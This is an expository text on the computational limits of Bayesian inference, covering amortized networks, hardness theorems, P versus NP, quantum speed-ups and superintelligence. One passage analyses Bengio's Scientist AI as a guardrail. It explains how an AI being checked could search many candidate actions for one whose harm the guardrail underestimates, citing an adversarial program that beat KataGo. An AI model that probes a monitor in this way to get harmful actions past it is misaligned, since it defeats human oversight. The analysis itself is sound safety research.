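A hospital that will use one diagnostic model for thousands of patients can do most of the computing before the first patient arrives. It simulates a few million patients from the model, records each one's diseases and findings, and trains a neural network to predict the diseases from the findings. Simulation is fast because it runs from causes to effects, and the network learns to infer causes from effects. Diagnosing a real patient then takes a single pass through the network. This is called amortized inference because the computation used for training is spread over all later patients. A Markov chain has to start again for each patient.

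### Why log loss leads to the posterior

During training, a program penalizes the network by its log loss, which is −log₂ q if the network gave probability q to what turned out to be true. In a simulation of the earlier medical test, 90 of every 9,081 people who test positive are ill. If the network gives a 10% chance of illness after every positive test, its average loss on these people is 0.183 bits. If it gives 0.1%, the loss is 0.100 bits. The loss is lowest, at 0.080 bits, when the network gives the posterior, which is 90/9,081, or just under 1%. The program can find this minimum without applying Bayes' rule.

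Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that the same holds for any model. The average loss is a sum of two terms:

average loss = average entropy of the posterior + average of D(posterior, network)

The entropy measures how uncertain the posterior is, in bits. D, the relative entropy, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. Training can't change the posterior's entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the network closer to the posterior.

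Both averages weight simulated evidence by how often it occurs. Suppose a set of findings occurs in one simulated patient in a million, and the network outputs 1% where the posterior is 99%. This mistake raises the average loss by only 0.0000065 bits, so training does very little to correct it. The first term is usually unknown too, so when the loss stops falling, nobody can tell from it how far the network still is from the posterior.

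### Comparisons with exact posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues tested small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks where they could compute the posterior exactly. In one task, each sequence reveals a one-to-one matching of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The partner of a new symbol is equally likely to be any symbol not yet taken, so the exact uncertainty is easy to calculate. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, too many to memorize. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

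In another task, a system moves at random between five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. Each sequence has new probabilities, which the network receives at the start. Agarwal and colleagues trained the network on sequences of 20 symbols and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a variant whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier parts of the sequence.

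| Length of sequence | Average error, full transformer | Average error, variant |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits |
| 50 | 0.0288 bits | 1.79 bits |

Total ignorance about five symbols corresponds to 2.32 bits of entropy, so the variant is almost useless at length 50, but it looks nearly perfect at the training length. Good results on the training distribution therefore don't show whether a network has learned a general method. The full transformer seems to have learned something close to one, since its error grows smoothly with length. Training details also matter. A transformer of nearly the same size that Agarwal and colleagues had not optimized for this task had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large.

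Exact inference is easy in both tasks. Inferring the hidden states takes only a few dozen multiplications per symbol. The experiments show that training can find a fast algorithm where one exists, but they provide no evidence about problems without one. Most tests of this kind have the same limitation, because a researcher needs the exact answer for comparison. *Universal priors* (2026), for example, reports that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate in cases chosen so that the estimate was easy to compute.

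For harder models, researchers must compare the network with another approximation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes experiments by Reuter and co-authors, who used high-quality Markov chain runs as the reference for models such as mixtures of bell curves. Their transformers often matched or came close to the reference, and often stayed close on data unlike the training data.

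### Rare and shifted evidence

A prior-fitted network amortizes inference over many models. Each training example is a whole data set from a randomly chosen process, so the network learns to make predictions for tables it has never seen. The best known is TabPFN, which was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). Given a table of labeled rows and some new rows, it returns probabilities for the missing labels in one pass. *SelectPFN* (2026) describes it as competitive on small and medium tables with carefully tuned gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

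In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 and a similar network, TabICL v2, on 14 data sets in which the new rows came from a different source than the labeled ones. Accuracy fell on 12 of the 14. It dropped by 2.8 percentage points for credit defaults, 15.6 for heart disease and 83.5 for forest types, but rose by 9.4 points for incomes. In the synthetic training data, the labeled and new rows always come from the same process, so training doesn't prepare the networks for a difference between them.

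Part of this loss is model error, since an exact Bayesian whose prior excluded any such difference would also go wrong. But *BayesFlow 2* (2026) points out that a network given evidence unlike its simulations can also drift away from the posterior of its own model, which adds a computational gap to the model error. A Markov chain doesn't have this problem if it runs long enough, because it then gives the posterior of the model it uses, even if that model is wrong. The accuracy figures from Nguyen and colleagues don't separate the two errors. An earlier attempt to fix the model by retraining TabPFN on synthetic processes that change over time did not make any of the harmful shifts harmless, and it reduced accuracy on three sets of images.

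*Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the computational gap by comparing a trained network with well-tuned Markov chains that used the same model. The network turns random noise into posterior samples for any given measurement. One test problem was electrical impedance tomography, which infers the conductivity inside a body from electrical measurements at its surface. The network closely reproduced the posterior averages and ranges of uncertainty, with far fewer runs of the physical simulation than the chains. It became less accurate when the measurements were so precise that the posterior was very narrow, and when they were unlikely under the prior. Blechschmidt and colleagues explain that the network's training examples are spread over the whole range of the prior, while a Markov chain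 does most of its computation in the region that fits one particular measurement.

One proposed hybrid uses a Markov chain to correct the network's errors. The network proposes samples, and the chain accepts or rejects each one according to how probable it is under the true posterior and under the network's distribution. The chain's distribution converges to the exact posterior, provided the network can propose every state the posterior allows. But convergence can be slow. If the network assigns only a one-in-a-million chance to a region that holds 99% of the posterior probability, the chain needs about a million proposals to reach it.

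An agent could also try to detect when its network is likely to be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor that briefly retrains the network's last layers to change its predictions on a new batch of rows while keeping its predictions on known examples correct. If this is unusually easy, the new rows probably differ from the old ones. With TabICL, the monitor flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh, heart disease. It also flagged every batch in two shifts that hardly affected accuracy. The researchers chose one of the monitor's settings partly using known shifted data, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar shift.

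### Training as stored advice

The hardness theorems in earlier sections concern a single program that must work for inputs of every size. A trained network differs slightly because it is a fixed circuit for each input size, and its weights may contain the results of an enormous computation done beforehand. Complexity theorists model such stored results as advice, a string of polynomial length that an algorithm receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's size. The advice can take any amount of time to produce.

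Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if circuits of polynomial size could decide satisfiability for all formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, so even advice is unlikely to help with every NP problem. Some questions in the hierarchy have the form "for every move, is there a reply that works?" If the satisfiability circuits existed, a slightly larger circuit could construct each reply one bit at a time, so the question would be equivalent to "is there a small circuit that, for every move, produces a reply that works?" This doesn't require assuming that the circuit is correct, because each reply is easy to check. Replacing "for every … there is" with "there is … for every" in this way would make the higher levels of the hierarchy collapse.

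The theorem applies to amortized inference even if the model never changes. Take the Bayesian network described earlier, with n fair coins and one node for every possible clause of three variables. Add a rare event R, with probability 2⁻²ⁿ, that makes every clause node true whatever the coins show. Suppose an agent observes that all the clause nodes of some formula are true and wants the posterior of R. If the formula has no solution, R must have happened, so the posterior is 1. If it has a solution, the posterior is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. A trained network that was always within 0.49 of the posterior would therefore decide satisfiability. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no network of polynomial size can do this, however long it was trained. This holds even if the network runs a polynomial number of times for each question or makes random choices, since Leonard Adleman showed that advice can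 replace randomness.

Van Rooij and colleagues object that evolution or learning could not have stored all the answers people need. The theorem also strengthens this objection, because it applies to every compressed form of the answers that fits into polynomial space.

However, a network can violate the worst-case guarantee and still have an almost perfect average loss. With 100 coins, R happens once in 2²⁰⁰ simulations. A network that always gives R a probability near zero is right in practically every simulated case, although it is completely wrong for every formula without a solution. Liu drew the same contrast between guarantees that hold after every signal and guarantees that hold on average.

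Whether good average accuracy is feasible depends on the model. If each simulated record contains a random string s and the evidence is f(s) for a one-way function f, a network can fail even on typical evidence, as with the diffusion models described earlier. Suppose f gives every string a different value and is hard to invert even for polynomial-size circuits. The network sees f(s) and a random selection of positions in s, and must predict whether the number of ones in those positions is even or odd. A theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin implies that no polynomial-size network can do noticeably better than a coin toss. Its loss stays near 1 bit, while the exact posterior has a loss of 0. Someone who saw only the network's loss could not tell whether the evidence was uninformative or the computation was too hard.

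Even when a good network exists, training can also fail to find it. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a three-node network has weights that fit a given set of examples. In practice, people use much larger networks than necessary, which often makes good weights easier to find.

### Why protein structure prediction works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, roughly the one with the lowest energy. At a given temperature, lower-energy shapes are more probable, so finding the lowest-energy shape resembles finding a most probable explanation. In a standard idealization, the chain lies on a three-dimensional grid, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, and the energy falls with each pair of water-repelling amino acids that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in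 1998 that finding the lowest-energy fold in this model is NP-hard.

Yet trained networks predict the shapes of natural proteins very well. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. For the median protein, its error in the position of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with about 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

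One explanation is that natural proteins are easy cases. A cell has to fold its proteins within a reasonable time, so evolution would tend to eliminate sequences whose best fold is very hard to find. This selection does not apply to the hard sequences in Berger and Leighton's proof.

AlphaFold 2 also has evidence that the idealized problem leaves out. Its input includes the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold 2 was markedly less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, which suggests that much of its accuracy depends on this evidence. Similarities to the many known structures in its training data also help.

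James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 could also judge the quality of a proposed structure without using related sequences. They suggested that the network has learned something like an energy function, and that the related sequences mainly give it a starting point for its search. If so, protein prediction resembles medical imaging, where a rough first estimate can make an otherwise intractable posterior easy to sample from.

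These explanations are compatible, and none requires the network to solve the NP-hard problem. The network's success shows that a proof of hardness for arbitrary sequences was a poor guide to how hard the problem is for the sequences biologists care about.

### An AI trained to approximate the posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful AI system, called Scientist AI, on amortized inference. One part generates theories about the world, with probabilities proportional to prior times likelihood. The prior halves with each additional bit needed to write a theory down, so ten extra bits make a theory about a thousand times less probable a priori. A second part answers questions by approximating the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The designers want the system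 to explain the world without having goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high.

Averaging over theories matters for safety. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and only one predicts that an action will cause harm. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, but the posterior gives harm a probability of 50%.

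Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference is intractable. They argue that more computing power should still bring the system's answers closer to the correct posterior, because the training objective has a single optimum, at that posterior, and the system can generate as much training data as it needs from its own theories. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page and perfect play is infeasible to compute, but a network trained on simulated games became better than any human.

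Even when the optimum is unique, getting near it may take an impractical amount of computation, so convergence in the limit is compatible with all the hardness results. A program that lists every theory and adds up the predictions also converges to the posterior, but only after an astronomically long time. In the one-way function example, more training might bring no visible improvement until the amount of computation became exponential.

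Training can also miss important theories. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a search for all the mountains in the world by someone who can barely see and has only an altimeter. Suppose the system has found theory A, which gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, but not theory B, which is equally probable and gives it a 90% chance. The correct answer is 45.5%, but the system outputs 1%. The training objective compares probabilities only for theories the system has tried, so the loss can be zero if the system never tries B. An error estimate based on disagreement among the known theories would miss B too. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting the search from all existing human theories, which reduces the problem but doesn't help with theories nobody has thought of.

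They also expect limited computing power to influence which theories the system prefers. If drawing predictions from a theory takes too much computation, the system will underestimate how well the theory fits the data. For large molecules, it would favor chemistry over quantum physics, much as human scientists do. This makes the system more practical, but it also biases the system toward theories whose predictions take little computation, so its errors are not random.

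*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that associations in data, however many, cannot by themselves identify the correct causal model. This limit comes from the evidence rather than from computation, so even an exact posterior would remain divided among the causal models that fit the data until someone did an experiment to tell them apart.

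Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They assume convergence, meaning that as training continues, the share of questions the system gets noticeably wrong shrinks to zero, for questions drawn from the distribution it will meet in use. Their proof that the system will rarely be overconfident follows almost directly from this assumption. If the system reports a probability above 99% where the posterior is below 98%, its error exceeds one percentage point, and by assumption such errors become rare. They call the posterior an intractable target in general and leave the size of the remaining error to future work.

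Their main safety argument, which relies less on accuracy, is that a dangerous system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training gives it no incentive to do so. The argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of computing power, or questions designed to mislead the system.

Such questions are a serious problem for a guardrail because the AI it checks may be able to choose them. If the guardrail badly underestimates the harm of one action in a million, and an AI can submit a million different actions, the chance that at least one harmful action passes is about 63%. In Go, for example, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could beat the exploiting program, but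 it had learned to steer the game into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged.

Bengio and colleagues recommend using safety margins and giving no answer when the uncertainty is large. A margin requires a reliable limit on the system's error. Dagum and Luby showed that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 0.49 on every question. For some questions, a fast guardrail must therefore either give no answer or risk being badly wrong. If it blocks an action whenever it gives no answer, it avoids that risk but also blocks some harmless actions.

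## Could new algorithms or new machines remove the limit?

Nearly all hardness theorems for inference depend on P ≠ NP or a related unproved assumption, so a new algorithm could in principle remove the limits they describe. A new kind of computer might also get around them.

### What the theorems assume

The table lists the main assumptions from weakest to strongest. Each one implies all those above it.

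| Assumption | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|
| P ≠ PP | Exact posteriors would be tractable. |
| P ≠ NP | Posteriors within a fixed factor, and most probable explanations, would be tractable. |
| RP ≠ NP | The same tasks would be tractable with a small chance of error. |
| One-way functions exist | Posterior sampling would be tractable for typical evidence. |
| Exponentially hard one-way functions exist | Inverting a function on typical inputs would never take exponential time, but it could still take more than polynomial time. |

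The order follows from how the classes contain one another. PP contains NP, so if P equaled PP, P would also equal NP. RP lies between P and NP, so if P equaled NP, RP would equal both. If RP equaled NP, a fast randomized program could recover an input of any easily computed function one bit at a time, and no function would be one-way. Nobody has proved the converse of any of these implications, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist. Liu's result about average payoffs assumes BPP ≠ SZK instead, and nobody knows how that assumption relates to one-way functions.

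For typical evidence, the limit rests on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Gupta and colleagues used this assumption to show that posterior sampling can be intractable even with a learned prior. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved something close to the converse in 1989. If there are no one-way functions, a fast program can run any simulation backwards. Suppose a simulator turns a string of coin flips into a patient's diseases and findings. Given typical findings, the program picks a string of flips that would have produced them, with all such strings about equally likely. Running the simulator forwards on that string then gives diseases drawn from the posterior.

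If one-way functions don't exist, inference on typical evidence is tractable for every model that is easy to simulate, even if P ≠ NP. The theorem guarantees this only for infinitely many input sizes, not necessarily all. "Typical" means typical of the simulator's output, so the inference algorithm could still fail on rare evidence or in a world unlike its model.

### Where P versus NP stands

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how close a proof is. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, then raising it to 96% in November after both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the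 first time that a proof "is not far".

Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on December 3 that he expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights. He adds that nobody really understands why neural networks are as powerful as they are. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. The reader added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless, since a proof had to rule out every other arrangement.

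Fortnow's own record gives the reader some support. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and failed to imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the several hundred solved problems OpenAI released in October brought P versus NP no closer to a solution, and that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

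The case for P ≠ NP rests on two main arguments, which Bill Gasarch sets out in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. This argument became weaker when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Gasarch finds the second more compelling. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP, and tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to satisfiability, so P = NP would mean that researchers in many fields had all missed a fast method. Other hardness conjectures have much less support. For example, only 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero.

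Fortnow points out that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis already is. According to Szeider, OpenAI's best version is just an exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a version that uses no randomness. Like OpenAI's, it counts solutions, so it also computes exact posteriors in Cooper's networks in less than exponential time, for formulas with three variables per clause. The advance doesn't extend to all of NP. The best algorithm for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still takes about 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into satisfiability adds too many variables.

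Fortnow also asks what a fast algorithm for NP could do, apart from breaking codes, that people can't already do by other means. A practical one would solve planted clique problems, such as finding a hidden clique of 40 among a million people, which no known method can do in a feasible time. It would also solve many other problems in which the evidence is sufficient but consists of a very large number of weak signals.

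### Limits that need no assumption

Some computations have a proven minimum number of steps. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ additions and multiplications. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

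For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 means 10¹⁸ operations, 2.37 means about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, and 2.25 means about 3 × 10¹³. No algorithm can achieve the 10¹² operations that an exponent of 2 would have given. Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound than by the exact value, because he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

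The same month brought a lower bound for a computation much closer to inference. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose one of two tasks at random. Ann chooses the first with probability 0.7 and Bob chooses it with probability 0.4. An agent learns that they chose different tasks. The probability of this evidence is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

This is the permanent of the table of their probabilities. (The determinant has a minus sign between the two products, which gives 0.30.) With n people and n tasks, the probability of the evidence that no two people chose the same task is also the permanent, which has one term for each way of assigning one person to each task. A Bayesian network can represent this with one node for each person's choice and one for each pair of people. A pair's node is true if their choices differ.

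Anthropic proved that any algebraic circuit for the permanent needs at least 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. An algebraic circuit is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse intermediate results. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound later the same day. VP is the class of polynomials that have small algebraic circuits, and VNP consists of exponentially long sums of such polynomials. The permanent is in VNP, and the bound shows that it is not in VP, so the two classes differ.

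For inference, this means that any method that only adds and multiplies table entries, as variable elimination does, takes more than polynomial time to compute some exact probabilities, whether or not P equals NP. However, the bound grows slowly. For a table with n = 2²⁷ (about 134 million) rows, it is n³ operations, ignoring the constant, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ. The bound also applies only to exact computation. The Markov chain method of Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda quickly approximates the permanent of any table without negative entries, so an agent could use it to estimate the probability in this example to within 1%.

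Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, because they can examine the digits of a number and decide what to do next. For example, the permanent and determinant of a table of whole numbers differ only in the signs of some terms, and changing a sign never affects whether a sum of whole numbers is odd or even. A program can therefore tell whether the permanent is odd by computing the determinant, which is easy, and checking whether that is odd. An algebraic circuit over the real numbers cannot compute whether a number is odd.

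Fortnow gives another example of how the two settings differ on the blog Computational Complexity. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a circuit computes anything other than zero, which a randomized program can do quickly by trying random numbers as inputs. VP ≠ VNP therefore doesn't settle whether ordinary programs can solve #P problems in polynomial time. It doesn't even rule out small, very shallow Boolean circuits for #P, and ruling those out would be a weaker result than showing that NP problems have no small circuits.

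### Broken codes and one-way functions

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they reported that the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

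An attack of this kind can make a code unsafe even if it does not run in polynomial time. If a code has 128-bit keys and a new method reduces the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, the code is no longer safe against a well-funded attacker. But if the method takes 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit keys, the function behind the code may still be one-way, and longer keys would restore its security.

Even a polynomial-time attack on one family of codes would rule out only the functions it inverts. Showing that no one-way functions exist would require showing that every easily computed function is easy to invert on typical inputs, including functions that nobody has thought of using in a code. Leonid Levin found a single function that represents them all. Its input consists of a program and a string. It runs the program on the string for a limited time, then outputs the program and the result.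 If some program computes a one-way function, a random input contains that program with a small but fixed probability, and in those cases inverting Levin's function means inverting the one-way function. The standard way to make it hard to invert nearly every time is to apply it to many independent inputs at once. In this strengthened form, Levin's function is one-way if any function is, so an attack on it would show that one-way functions don't exist.

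The discovery is still some evidence about one-way functions, since people believe in them mainly because particular candidates have resisted attack. As Anthropic and OpenAI put it, systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". If AI systems keep breaking candidates that had resisted human cryptographers for decades, it will become harder to justify believing that the rest are secure. But a candidate that also resists these much stronger attackers will deserve more trust than any had before. The theorem about diffusion models holds as long as any one-way function exists, though the example with records of two primes and their product becomes easy if someone finds a fast way to factor.

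### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can factor large numbers in polynomial time, using the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. It would make some inference problems easy, such as recovering the primes in those records. But factoring has a special structure, a hidden repeating pattern that the algorithm detects, and nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, note that after decades of work there appears to be no efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems or for the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography.

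A quantum computer can hold all N assignments in a superposition, but a measurement returns just one of them, so the computer can't simply try every assignment at once and read off the one that works. Each assignment has a number called an amplitude, and the measurement returns that assignment with probability equal to the square of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are all equal, measuring is no better than guessing.

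Lov Grover found a way to increase the amplitude of the solution before measuring. If there are four assignments and one is a solution, each starts with an amplitude of 1/2, so a measurement would find the solution with probability 1/4. The computer first flips the sign of the solution's amplitude, which it can do by checking the formula on the whole superposition. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. The computer then reflects every amplitude about that average, replacing each amplitude a with 2 × 1/4 − a. The three wrong assignments now have an amplitude of 0 and the solution has an amplitude of 1, so a measurement is certain to find it.

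With more assignments, each step raises the solution's amplitude by roughly 2/√N at first, and the computer needs about 0.79 × √N steps. For 100 variables, it needs about 2⁵⁰ steps instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰. At a billion steps per second, that takes about ten days instead of up to 4 × 10¹³ years. But 200 variables again require about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Charles Bennett and co-authors proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm that can only test assignments can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. To solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, a quantum algorithm would have to exploit the structure of the formulas.

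Guang Hao Low, Theodore Yoder and Isaac Chuang applied the same idea to Bayesian networks in 2014. If the evidence has probability p, rejection sampling needs about 1/p simulations for each sample it keeps, while a quantum computer needs a number of steps proportional to 1/√p. In the earlier example, where the evidence had probability 2⁻⁵⁰, rejection sampling took 26 years to obtain 738 samples at a billion draws per second. A quantum computer would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, which would take 20 seconds at the same rate, though that rate is very optimistic for a quantum machine. With evidence of probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it would need about 21 years. A square-root speed-up could be very useful in practice, but it only roughly doubles the amount of evidence an agent can handle, and the problem remains intractable.

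A theorem from November 2026 also limits what quantum computers can do on typical inputs. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the result, which the start-up Physical Superintelligence obtained with an internal Claude model. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a huge table of random bits, and its work is measured by the number of entries it looks up. For most tables, an ordinary computer can answer almost as reliably as a quantum one with only polynomially more look-ups.

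The proof uses the fact that if a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the table's bits. Physical Superintelligence proved that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit that noticeably influences its value. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, substitute its value and repeat. Once no influential bit remains, the probability is almost constant, so the computer can give the answer without more look-ups.

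The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random tables. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, which relies on structure that random tables lack. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage on random tables when the task is to find an easily checked solution. An agent that wants an explanation of its evidence might therefore gain more from a quantum computer than one that only wants to know whether a probability exceeds a threshold. However, nobody has found a comparable advantage for Bayesian networks in general.

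Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved that PP contains every problem a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, so exact inference is at least as hard as any of those problems. Aaronson showed in 2004 that if a quantum computer could condition on any outcome, however improbable, without first having to produce it, it could solve every problem in PP in polynomial time, including exact inference. Real quantum computers have to produce the outcome first, which can take exponentially many steps.

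## Do these limits bind a superintelligent system?

A superintelligent system, meaning one that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, would still be a physical computer, and on the usual assumptions it could not quickly approximate every posterior. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines and don't compare the two. It therefore doesn't follow from them that even a very intelligent machine would gain little from its intelligence, although several writers have drawn that conclusion from limits of this kind.

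### An argument from diminishing returns

More than a decade ago, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of most real problems grows faster than their size. He was objecting to Vernor Vinge's prediction that a machine smarter than people would soon design a still smarter one, and so on at an increasing pace. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemists still can't solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations take time proportional to the square of the system's size.

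Naam then supposes that designing a mind of intelligence J likewise takes work proportional to J². A team with intelligence 1 designs an AI with intelligence 2. In the same time, that AI can do twice as much work as the team, so it can design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (a factor of √2). The next successor is only 19% more intelligent than the one before it, and however many generations follow, their intelligence never exceeds twice that of the first AI.

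The ceiling appears because every generation gets the same amount of time. If the team needed one year, then under the same assumptions the AI needs two years to get from intelligence 2 to 4, four more to reach 8, and eight more to reach 16. Intelligence then grows steadily and without limit, though not at Vinge's increasing pace. The essayist Gwern makes this objection in terms of computing power in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, arguing that each doubling requires more computing power than the last, but an AI that can obtain more computers can supply it.

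Nathan Myhrvold wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who can make progress on such problems need not fear running out of work, at least for now.

Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind both arguments roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes. (Gwern's examples include satisfiability, inference in Bayesian networks, theorem proving and Go.)
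2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. If each AI has only small long-term consequences, so do all AIs together.

The argument's premises imply that AI makes little difference, however intelligent it becomes. Gwern accepts the logic but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

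Applied to belief, the argument runs together three claims that need different support:

- **No fast agent is accurate on all inputs.** This follows from Dagum and Luby's theorem, given its assumptions about NP.
- **No fast agent is accurate on inputs designed to be hard, such as encrypted evidence.** This requires one-way functions and, for any particular cipher, that nobody can break it.
- **A superintelligence would be little more accurate than people.** No hardness theorem supports this.

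Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, writes that the P versus NP question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as computers. Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones people inherited from evolution, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

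### What a trillion times more computation buys

Suppose an agent gets a trillion times more computing power, roughly the growth that Naam describes. If its method tries all 2ⁿ settings of n variables, it can handle about 40 more variables, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. A method that takes n³ steps could handle inputs 10,000 times larger.

For satisfiability with three variables per clause, known methods are faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The PPSZ algorithm goes through the variables in random order. It sets a variable's value if a small number of clauses force it, and otherwise guesses. For formulas with a single solution, at least about 61% of the variables are forced on average, so the algorithm has to guess the other 39% correctly. This takes about 2^(0.386n) attempts, or 1.307ⁿ. Jiang and Cai (2026), in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, lowered the proven base for all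 such formulas from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. Variants that bias the guesses are slightly faster. With a base of 1.307, a trillion times more computation lets the algorithm handle about 103 more variables.

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 eventually beat exponential running times with any fixed base, but only on inputs too large to write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's version and estimates when its proven running time becomes shorter than that of the best earlier methods. This takes about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables for general formulas, or about 2⁴²⁰ clauses (more than 10¹²⁶) for formulas with only as many clauses as variables. The paper also shows that better constants can't bring the crossover for general formulas down to a practical size. Under the same cost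 model, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Physics limits how much computation an agent can gain by adding hardware. A system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, and the physicist Seth Lloyd used this limit in 2002 to estimate that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The table gives the largest n that an agent could handle with each of three amounts of computation, ignoring constant factors.

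| Steps the method takes | 10¹⁸ operations | 10³⁰ operations (a trillion times more) | 10¹²⁰ operations (Lloyd's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 99 | 398 |
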